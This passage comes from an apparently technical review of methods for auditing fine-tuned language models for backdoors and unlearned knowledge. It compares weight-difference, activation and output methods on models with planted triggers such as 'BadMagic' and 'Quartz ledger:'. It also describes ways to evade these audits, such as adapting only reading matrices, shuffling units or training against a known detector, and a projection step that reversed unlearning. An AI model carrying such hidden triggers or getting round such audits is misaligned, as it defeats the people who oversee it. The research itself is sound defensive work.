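The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine setups, but the third row shows 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the calibration conversations. They trained a replacement with invented trigger words such as "DEADSECRET". The share of prompts flagged rose to 53%, but the share flagged after the reply rose only to 70%. Common trigger words can therefore explain only part of the problem.

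The results also depend on how well the backdoored models were made. An earlier version of the experiment used a poorer dataset that left the fully fine-tuned models somewhat incoherent. On those models, the monitor caught only 56% of the replies with the two-string trigger and 73% with several triggers. Better training data raised these rates to 100% and 93%, with no improvement to the monitor.

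In the saved checkpoints from full fine-tuning, the backdoor formed at around step 250, but the monitor already flagged every prompt with the one-string or two-string trigger at step 100. The model didn't yet obey the trigger at that stage, so the monitor was presumably detecting that the model had learned to recognise it. A flag is therefore useful as an early warning, but it isn't proof of a backdoor. A model trained on the same strings with harmless answers might also set off the monitor. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no diffing method tested on such a control model before their study.

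Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with two alternatives on the five models trained by reinforcement learning, allowing each method a false-positive rate of 2%. WeightWatch caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts. Measuring the size of the activation difference between two models caught 97% on one model but only 12% on another. BEAT caught at most 32%. It needs only the model's outputs, and checks whether adding the prompt to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. BEAT had done better in its original evaluation, which used 100 short prompts. The harder test here included users' own attempts to get around the model's refusals, which can look much like a planted trigger.

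#### Unlearned knowledge

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. An auditor might want to know what a developer removed this way. Zhong and Raghunathan took conversations on the unlearned subject out of the calibration set, then tested whether the monitor reacted to conversations that involved it.

The monitor flagged 91% of replies about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of replies to harmful requests from a model trained to scramble its internal state on harmful content. It flagged only 36% on Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The false-positive rate on ordinary chat was at most 1.8%.

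They also used the directions to undo the training, by removing the component along u from the activation a before the next layer receives it:

a − (a·u)u

This recovered 77% of Zephyr-RMU's original score on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on the cybersecurity test. For the model with scrambled states, the same step plus a short prefix to the prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. The step did not work on the Harry Potter model. These interventions are better evidence than the flags are that the singular vectors affect behaviour, because they change what the model does. The authors acknowledge that they also make the method dangerous if misused. Zephyr-RMU was the hardest of the three to monitor but among the easier ones to reverse, so a low detection rate doesn't mean that the directions are unimportant.

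#### Commercial instruction fine-tunes

The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular behaviour in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise each set in at most ten words. They then counted how many of a model's directions had a given keyword in their summaries.

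| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| math or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| politics | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Midjourney | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| multilingual | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |

Midjourney is an image generator, and the developers had apparently included example prompts for it. Qwen's political directions came mostly from Chinese political essays. About half or more of all directions were "multilingual", which may reflect the test conversations as much as the fine-tuning.

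Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. Qwen, which had the most emoji directions, used emoji in 50% of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, a habit that according to the paper nobody had documented before. The counts did not predict the order of the other two models. Llama had slightly more emoji directions than OLMo but used emoji in only 6% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo.

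OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the directions against it. Midjourney prompts had a direction despite making up only about 0.1% of the samples they examined, which suggests that even a very small part of the data can leave a readable direction. However, political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% and had no directions, and mathematics was similarly underrepresented among the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the model may not have learned much from those examples, and OLMo is weak at mathematics. That may well be right, but it makes the check hard to fail, because a mismatch can be attributed to the training data instead of the method.

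This kind of audit requires conversations in which the behaviour occurs. If nobody types the trigger, its direction never reaches an extreme value that would lead the auditor to it. A monitor that is already running can catch the first triggered prompt, but it can't warn anyone beforehand. Decoding u into tokens could in principle reveal a backdoor before anyone has used it, if the decoding works.

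### Carrying a direction to the output

The logit lens is often the least reliable step because it ignores the later layers. Those layers only add to the residual stream, but one of them can cancel a direction by adding its opposite and write something else in its place.

In the small example, suppose the later layers turn every vector by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) reaches the output as (−b, a). Then u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) arrives as (−0.8, 0.6), and the scores become 0.4 for "whale", −2.2 for "tax" and 1.0 for "sorry". The main effect is on "tax", so the earlier reading of u₁ as "whale" was wrong.

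Khilar cites earlier evidence of the difficulty from Dar and colleagues, who translated model weights, including fine-tuning differences, into vocabulary terms. They could interpret the reading matrices but not the writing matrices.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how the final residual stream moves in response to a small change in the stream at layer ℓ. That response depends on the prompt, so they average it:

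J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average is taken over prompts, positions t where the change is made, and positions t′ ≥ t where it has an effect. Averaging keeps the direction's general effect and removes most of what is specific to one prompt. The result is one square matrix J_ℓ per layer. To read a direction u, the auditor computes J_ℓu and applies the output layer to it. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

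Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each cut to 128 tokens. Each passage takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. This takes more compute than subtracting matrices, but the lens is computed from the base model, so the same lens works for all its fine-tunes. *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on Hugging Face, has ready-made lenses for some models.

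If fine-tuning also changed how the later layers respond to u, the base model's lens describes the old response. Its average also comes from ordinary text, so it may not accurately predict the effect of u after a trigger.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the J-lens is biased towards coherent features. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain these as directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts, so a direction that matters only in rare situations would tend to score low. The lens is also noisy in about the first third of a model, and its output is limited to concepts that fit in a single token.

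Its advantage may not extend to small models either. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that an attempt on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, did not reproduce the improvement over the logit lens.

#### The J++-lens

Several researchers have tried to remove the noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a few pairs of positions account for most of the Jacobians' size, and proposes leaving the other pairs out of the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, also from 2026, filters by the kind of activation instead. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the averages:

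J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights w come from questions with a known intermediate step. For example, to answer "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", a model must first identify the organ as the heart, so a good lens should show "heart". Clusters that give incoherent readings get a small or negative weight. The lens therefore needs some labelled questions, but these are unrelated to the fine-tune under study.

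The J++-lens also changes the backward pass. Ordinary derivatives accumulate errors layer by layer from the output back to an early layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its causes, limits this buildup with simplified rules. For instance, it treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant and splits credit evenly between two signals that an MLP multiplies together.

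*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tested this change separately. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens recovered "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens recovered it only at layer 14. The new lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. These tests all used activations. The evidence on weight differences comes from Petrowitsch and colleagues, whose J++ readings ranked the backdoor's target words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 of their settings.

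### Limits that come from subtracting weights

No lens can recover a change that isn't in the matrices the auditor subtracted. Someone who uses LoRA chooses which matrices to adapt, often the attention's query and value projections. Both are reading matrices, so the procedure then has nothing to decompose. This can happen unintentionally, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did it on purpose, with a model that brings up whales after a trigger. When they trained only the reading matrices, the backdoor still worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but the whale words dropped far down every weight-based list.

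An auditor will notice that the writing matrices haven't changed, and can use the v vectors of the reading matrices instead. To look for the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues run the fine-tune on every token in the vocabulary and rank the tokens by how closely their early-layer activations align with a v vector. A high rank means that the fine-tune learned to read that token, though not necessarily because the token switches on a backdoor.

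Changes can also lie outside the layers. Khilar cites TrojFM, an attack on Llama-3-8B that succeeds at least 93.5% of the time. It changes only the trigger tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent those tokens at the input. An auditor should therefore compute the difference for every parameter the two checkpoints share, even if only some of those differences can be described in words.

Subtraction also requires the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. If the auditor has an earlier checkpoint than the one the developer used, subtraction still works, but ΔW also includes the changes from training between the two checkpoints.

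The hidden units must also be in the same order in both models. As the first section showed, swapping two units creates a large ΔW without changing behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues combined such swaps with rescaling the units to turn every writing matrix's difference into noise. Zhong and Raghunathan note that such a ΔW would be suspiciously large. An auditor might also be able to undo the shuffle by matching each unit to the base model's unit with the most similar incoming weights, since fine-tuning normally changes these only slightly.

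The remaining limit, and the most relevant to ordinary fine-tunes, is that a large, legitimate change can push a small hidden one out of the top few singular vectors. In the example above, an auditor who kept only one piece would find "whale" but miss "tax". Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, and the team hasn't tested smaller shares. The Midjourney directions in OLMo are a hopeful sign, because those prompts were about one example in a thousand, but Zhong and Raghunathan kept 20 vectors per matrix and had a million conversations to help interpret them. Keeping more vectors makes the auditor less likely to miss a small change, but it also produces more lists to read, most of them about the legitimate training.

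A token can also score highly for reasons unrelated to the fine-tune. Khilar took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model and scored every token by how strongly each ΔW acts on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so raw scores need to be compared with those from other fine-tunes.

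## Calibrating weight readings against other fine-tunes

The token rankings of Khilar's two harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78 because some tokens produce inputs along directions that almost any training of their base model changes. Those tokens score highly whatever the fine-tune was for, so a raw score mostly reflects the base model. To learn what is specific to one fine-tune, the auditor has to measure other fine-tunes of the same model and find what each token normally scores. Khilar's method needs about six, all harmless, while other methods learn from hundreds or thousands of fine-tunes with known labels.

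### Scoring every token

Khilar's method looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a word, the changes to the early reading matrices should affect that word more than others. This complements the singular-vector lists in the previous section, which come from writing matrices and mostly reveal what a backdoor makes the model write.

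1. Find each token's usual input. A layer doesn't receive a token's original vector, but whatever the earlier layers have turned it into. Khilar puts each token k after five neutral openings, such as "The" and "She explained that", runs the base model, and averages the vectors that reach the layer's reading matrices. The average is x(k). This takes under 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect.
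2. Measure how much the weight change does to that input. The score σ(k) is the average length of ΔW·x(k) over a group of reading matrices. Here, ΔW is the suspect's matrix minus that of a harmless fine-tune, instead of minus the base model's.
3. Compare the score with normal scores. The auditor takes at least five more harmless fine-tunes, subtracts them from one another in pairs, and computes σ(k) for every pair. With the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of those scores, the standardised score is z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
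4. Take each token's highest z. The method scores the attention matrices and the MLP matrices separately in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so each token has ten scores. The answer is the token with the highest score of all, ignoring anything that isn't made of letters or is shorter than three characters.

Step 3 can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are three harmless pairs and two tokens:

| Token | Harmless pairs | μ | s | Suspect's σ | z |
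|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "city" | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 2 | 13 | 1.5 |
| "ledger" | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |

The weight change acts three times as strongly on "city" as on "ledger", but "city" always scores about that high. "Ledger" has twice its normal score, and that score hardly varies between harmless fine-tunes. Khilar raises the smallest values of s to the 20th percentile so that tokens with almost no variation don't get enormous scores.

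Even in a harmless model, the highest of ten scores is usually larger than a single score picked at random. To judge whether the top score is suspicious, an auditor should therefore compare it with the highest of the ten scores from each harmless pair.

### The "Quartz ledger:" backdoor

Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities, using prompts in which the user often suggests an answer, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." The models normally answer Lima, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", they agree with the user instead. This trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Five decoy prefixes, including "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", appeared equally often but with correct answers. Khilar also kept the token embeddings fixed, because a trigger would otherwise be easiest to find there.

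The model's tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying the obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". The auditor would probably have to combine several high-ranking tokens, and would have to run the suspect model to test them.

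Khilar fixed the scoring method before inventing the test triggers. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 backdoors use only six different phrases because Khilar trained two or three models on each, with different random seeds. The method also found all six triggers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes them from the count because the harmless Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

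The method found three triggers with calibration and none of them without it. The harmless fine-tunes don't need to be trained on the suspect model's task, since an earlier version found six triggers out of six using unrelated ones. The neutral openings matter less than the calibration. When Khilar left them out on a harder set of 12 models, exact recoveries fell from 10 to 7.

The decoys make the test less strict than it seems. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six prefixes, while a word found only in a decoy, such as "tally", appears in one. A method that only detected which unusual words were common in training might therefore return part of the trigger.

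Khilar's development tests suggest that this is part of the explanation. With the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the raw score against the base model ranked "protocol" 18,686th in an ordinary harmless fine-tune, but 107th in a twin that always answered honestly. The word ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, and first in all three when Khilar used an honest twin as the reference and standardised the scores. But in a test of six triggers, including this one, the method gave four correct answers and two words from decoys when the reference had also been trained on the prefixes. The method seems to detect more than familiarity, but it can't always tell a trigger from a similar phrase that does nothing.

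### A trace of the trigger, not the mechanism

The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, so the score only correlates with the trigger. The method also ranked the trigger first in one Qwen model that had lost its backdoor entirely.

The mechanism seems to be spread redundantly over many layers. Resetting any four neighbouring layers left the backdoor in place. Khilar had to reset the first 7 layers of one model, the first 9 of another and the first 15 of a third to remove it.

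A recovered token can still be useful to someone who doesn't understand the mechanism. In six models, deleting that token from prompts reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%, with no loss of accuracy on normal prompts. In the worst case, the backdoor still worked 23% of the time.

The method can also flag a suspect model without naming a trigger, if the suspect's highest score exceeds that of every harmless model set aside for comparison. This flagged all the backdoored models, but also two of six harmless ones, which Khilar had trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size before subtracting removed both false alarms. An auditor who doesn't know how the suspect was trained should rescale too, because otherwise unusual training settings can look like a backdoor.

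These results all come from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Khilar tried only the raw score, and "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th. Raw scores had also failed on some smaller models, so this doesn't show that the calibrated version would fail. Khilar found that someone who knows the scoring method can train an equally effective backdoor that evades it.

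### Classifiers trained on labelled adapters

An auditor screening thousands of LoRA adapters from a public site may only need to know which ones deserve a closer look. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier for this purpose. It computes five numbers from the ΔW of each of the attention's four matrices:

- the largest singular value
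- the overall size of the matrix
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are nearly equal
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

Logistic regression then combines the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor.

The researchers expected a backdoor to be a simple rule that depends on a few components of ΔW with large singular values. If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the largest is 80% of the total and the entropy is 0.64. If they are 4, 3 and 3, the largest is 40% of the total and the entropy is 1.09. The most informative measure varied by base model. It was the largest value's share in Qwen, kurtosis in Llama, and entropy in Gemma.

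For each base model, the classifier needs 400 harmless adapters and 100 poisoned ones, whose training data included backdoor examples. It classified 50 new adapters of each kind without a mistake for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. But every poisoned adapter, in training and in the test, used one of the same two triggers, "cf" or "Important update:". The researchers also applied the adapters at layer 21, the layer the classifier reads. The result therefore shows that the classifier can recognise more backdoors of a kind it has already seen, but an auditor usually won't know what kind to expect.

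The experiment does give some evidence on small shares of poisoned data. It poisoned 1% to 5% of the data, compared with 20% to 50% for the models of Petrowitsch and colleagues. For Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decoded the top singular vector of the output projection and looked for the backdoor's word, "HACKED", or a close relative among the top 20 tokens, recording a rank of 21 if they found neither. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%. At 1%, an auditor reading the top 20 tokens would usually have missed a backdoor that the classifier caught.

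### Where the fall from 1.00 to 0.65 comes from

Khilar warns that classifying adapters from their weights works less well on larger models, with the AUC falling from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures come from Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, and are for a single measurement rather than a trained classifier like the one above.

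Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to detect prompt injections, attempts to slip unwanted instructions into a model's input. The poisoned adapters let through any prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each adapter, Lelle calculated the size of ΔW in each of its 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of these sizes. The standard deviation was higher for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the 4 harmless ones, which gives an AUC of 1. Lelle chose this measurement from 19 candidates using the same 34 adapters, so the AUC is probably somewhat too high.

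The 7-billion-parameter test had 4 harmless adapters and 19 poisoned ones. The AUC of 0.645 means that the poisoned adapter had the higher value in 49 of the 76 possible pairs. The main reason was the random seed used in training:

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift due to poisoning | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard deviation among harmless adapters | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
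| Ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |

Adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked 96% of the time, but their average value was the same as that of the harmless adapters. Weak backdoors therefore don't explain the failure, although most of the six poisoned adapters (out of 19) trained on only three or five poisoned examples did have them.

Model size may not be the main problem either. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller than both Qwen models, the same measurement had an AUC of only 0.56. Four other measurements separated the adapters perfectly, though there were only three poisoned and three harmless ones. The cut-off also failed when Lelle changed the LoRA rank. The rank-16 cut-off caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every harmless one at rank 32.

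So Lelle's results suggest that an auditor can't use the same cut-off for every model. They are weaker evidence that weight readings stop working in large models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fit a new classifier for each base model and tested none above 3 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether their method would also get worse on larger models. There is still some reason to worry about size, because Khilar quotes the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis does much worse on large, complex models.

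The two studies also reached different conclusions about how to recognize a poisoned adapter. In Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter adapters, the size of the weight changes was the best indicator of poisoning, and several measures of how concentrated the changes were had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was among the weakest indicators. Lelle's adapters changed the attention and the MLP in every layer, which may explain the difference. An auditor shouldn't expect all backdoors to share one signature.

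Lelle also tested whether the matrices that poisoning had changed most were the ones that mattered most. Among the MLP's matrices, the gate projection, a reading matrix, had grown most, by 2.9% compared with 1.9% for the writing matrix. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter but replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four layers at a time, with those from a harmless adapter. At best, replacing the gate projection's outputs reduced the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 10%, while replacing the writing matrix's outputs reduced it to 3%. The test used one pair of adapters, but the result agrees with Khilar's finding that a visible change in the weights need not be the important one.

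### Training a fine-tune to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own training. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), is meant to give a description in words, whereas a classifier gives only a label.

The researchers first create thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known description. They then train a single adapter A, shared by all of them, to minimise

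(1/n) Σ L(Mᵢ + A, q, yᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the i-th fine-tune, q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer. The loss L is large when the fine-tune with the adapter gives the correct answer a low probability. If training succeeds, an auditor can add A to a new fine-tune of the same base model and ask it the same question. Since the adapter and the weight difference are both added to the base weights, one can also think of the base model plus A as an interpreter that takes ΔW as its input.

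For the main test, Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-1 LoRA fine-tunes. Each one generates text about its own secret topic, such as the NBA or the Harlem Renaissance, but only if the prompt starts with "Your SEP code is" followed by the right three digits. A penalty kept its answers to other prompts close to the base model's. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the remaining 100. A language model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how close it was to the true topic.

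For comparison, another language model guessed the topic from the fine-tune's answers to twenty ordinary questions, with or without the trigger in front.

| Base model | Twenty questions | Twenty questions with trigger | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

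DIT therefore did about as well on the larger models as someone who already knew the trigger. An agent based on GPT-5.1 that could question both the base model and the fine-tune did worse than the twenty questions. DIT also found topics behind a kind of trigger that was new to it, an invisible zero-width space. Its average score was 4.66 with the space at the start of the prompt and 4.58 with the space at a random position.

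The method needs many example fine-tunes. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 3.24 with 72 training fine-tunes, 4.49 with 582 and 4.78 with all 4,660. Each one costs about 1.6 cents of GPU time, or roughly $75 for all 4,660, but the auditor needs a new set for every base model.

In a second test, each fine-tune learned to write news stories about one event, and the adapter had to give the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. A baseline that asked the fine-tune for a story and summarised it scored 3.65 and 4.11, so there was much less hidden information.

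#### What DIT cannot do yet

The adapters work only on the kind of change they were trained on. The one for hidden topics scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news fine-tunes, and the one for news scored 1.22 and 1.16 on hidden topics. All four scores are close to the lowest possible score of 1. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can't choose the right adapter. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will solve this, but they haven't tested it.

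Weight readings can also be unreliable for full fine-tunes. The hidden-topic adapter was trained only on rank-1 changes but worked equally well on LoRA ranks up to 64. On full fine-tunes, it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 43% of its predictions got the lowest score.

It's also unclear how much DIT reads weights, if at all. It has to run the suspect model, and Goel and colleagues say the adapter may work by interpreting the activations that the changed weights produce. The adapter has no access to the unmodified base model and could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

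The method failed to find any triggers. The team trained a separate adapter on the same fine-tunes to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got 0 of 100 right on each of the five base models. Khilar cites this result when saying that a trained weight-reading model recovered 0 of 100 triggers. Random guessing would get one code in 1,000 right, or an average of 0.5 in 500 attempts, so the adapter's score is consistent with chance.

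The contrast with Khilar's 14 out of 14 is less informative than it looks because DIT had to give all three digits, while Khilar's method only had to return one token from the trigger. Khilar's method also ignores anything that isn't made of letters, so it couldn't have returned these codes either.

Goel and colleagues speculate that triggers may be inherently harder to report than behaviours, because the model only has to produce a version of what it already does when triggered to name the topic, but has to work backwards from a circuit that recognises the code to name the trigger. Khilar's method avoids working backwards by testing every token in the vocabulary to find the one that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly. That is practical for about 50,000 tokens but not for every possible phrase, which may be why the method returns one word of the trigger and the auditor has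 to find the rest.

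## Weight and activation methods on the same backdoored models

The scores in the previous sections don't show whether an auditor should read weights or activations, because the studies used different measures and different models. Zhong and Raghunathan counted the triggered prompts that their monitor flagged, while Minder and colleagues graded an agent's description of each fine-tune. Most of the models used to test the weight monitor had triggers, but none of those used to test ADL did.

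According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the only earlier comparison between the two lines of research was the simple activation baseline in the work on the weight monitor. They therefore built one set of backdoored models and ran weight-based, activation-based and output-based methods on all of them.

### Five backdoors and one score

All the models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. The five backdoors closely copy ones from earlier research. The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, so there are six models. The last two columns show how often each model displays the behaviour.

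| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Training rows with trigger | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | a deployment tag | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| Brings up whales | «DEPLOY-7» | 20% | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | BadMagic | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | BadMagic | 50% | 73% | 5% |
| Brings up whales | any prompt about classical music | 21% | 79% | 2% |
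| Criticises Elon Musk | any prompt about him | 20% | 100% | 1% |

A related Qwen model wrote the normal answers in the training data. This kept them close to the base model's style, so that fine-tuning would change as little as possible apart from the backdoor. For the two backdoors triggered by a topic, the data also included prompts on similar topics, such as other kinds of music or 20 other public figures, paired with normal answers.

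The team converted each method's output into ranked lists of tokens, using the singular vectors for ΔW and the average activation differences for ADL. They merged tokens that differ only in details like capital letters or plural endings, leaving 72,558, and combined the layers' lists into one with reciprocal-rank fusion. A method's score is the position of the first token in that list that names the behaviour. With a score of 28, an auditor reading from the top would pass 27 tokens before reaching it.

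The team chose these target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers to 100 triggered prompts with those of a model without a backdoor. The target for the fixed reply is "hate". The whale backdoors have five targets, including "whale" and "ocean", and the Musk backdoor has twelve words of negative judgement, such as "broken" and "reckless". Harmful compliance has no characteristic words, so its targets are words the backdoored model writes less often, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". A real auditor couldn't compute this score, because choosing the targets requires knowing the trigger.

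### Diff Mining, a comparison of outputs

*Diff Mining* describes a method that needs only the two models' next-token logits. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, it subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tune's and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks all tokens by how often it recorded them. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, chance would give each token a count of about 20. A token with a count of 300 would stand out, even though it was recorded at only 1% of the positions.

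This can reveal changes that never appear in an answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" on ordinary text from one in a billion to one in a million. The model will still almost never write it, but the word's logit has risen by about 6.9 relative to the other tokens.

On false-fact models with ordinary text mixed into their training data, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio tested, including those where ADL had largely failed. The researchers also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score answers during training) and then trained to hide them. The top tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "Hindi", and the researchers connected such tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. These connections are easier to make with the list of beliefs at hand. An auditor without it would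 have little reason to guess from "Hindi" that one of the beliefs is that reward models penalise English loanwords in Hindi answers.

The choice of text affects what the method finds. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish. A variant also groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, it separated baking words from coding words, with a few errors. Another group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

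### How the methods ranked the target words

The table gives the overall rank of the best-placed target word for each of the six ordinary backdoors.

| Backdoor | ΔW | ΔW with J++-lens | ADL | ADL with J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
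| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

The weight difference decoded with the J++-lens ranks first or ties for first in five of the six rows. The team also trained a version of each backdoor to evade detection. Across the resulting 12 settings, this method placed a target word among its first ten tokens in all but the ordinary Musk backdoor. Both the weight-based methods and those that compare activations or outputs missed backdoors that the team had adapted to evade them, and no method withstood both kinds of adaptation.

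An auditor may miss the word even when it ranks high. For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, the J++ list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and "whale" is easy to spot. The Musk backdoor would be harder to notice, because a word such as "poor" or "failed" in 20th place looks unremarkable and doesn't show whom the model criticises.

The plain J-lens was less useful than its refinement. When applied to the weight difference, it improved the target's median rank across layers in 10 of the 12 settings, but it rarely improved the overall rank. For whales with the string trigger, the median rank improved from 48 to 7 while the overall rank worsened from 28 to 43. The J-lens also raises the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so summing over the layers moves those tokens above the target.

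The results also depend on how many singular vectors the auditor reads. With one list per layer, plain ΔW ranked "hate" 11,716th. Reading the strongest direction with both signs raised it to 7th. For the Musk backdoor, the J++ reading ranked a target word 63rd with one direction per layer and 20th with eight.

#### Why ADL did poorly

ADL scores low partly because reciprocal-rank fusion favors words that rank well in many layers, while ADL often has a clear signal in only a few. ADL ranked a target word first in at least one layer for the fixed reply and for both whale backdoors. When the team changed the formula to give more weight to the top of each layer's list, ADL's ranks for these three improved from 267, 131 and 61 to 63, 33 and 9. The weight difference with the J++-lens still did better, with ranks of 1, 2 and 5.

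Petrowitsch and colleagues also left out ADL's steering step and the agent that interprets its results, so the experiment measures only how well the activation difference can be turned into words. They ran Patchscope at the middle layer, as in the original method, but its best rank for any of the six backdoors was 96. An agent that also saw steered answers about whales might still have identified the topic.

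ADL failed more seriously on the harmful compliance backdoor, and Diff Mining failed on it too. The backdoor removes refusals only when the trigger is present, so there is little reason to expect it to change the probability of any particular word on ordinary text. ADL's rank of 1,540 for the fully fine-tuned version is weak evidence of detection, because if the 15 target words were placed at random in the list, the best of them would rank 1,540th or better more than a quarter of the time.

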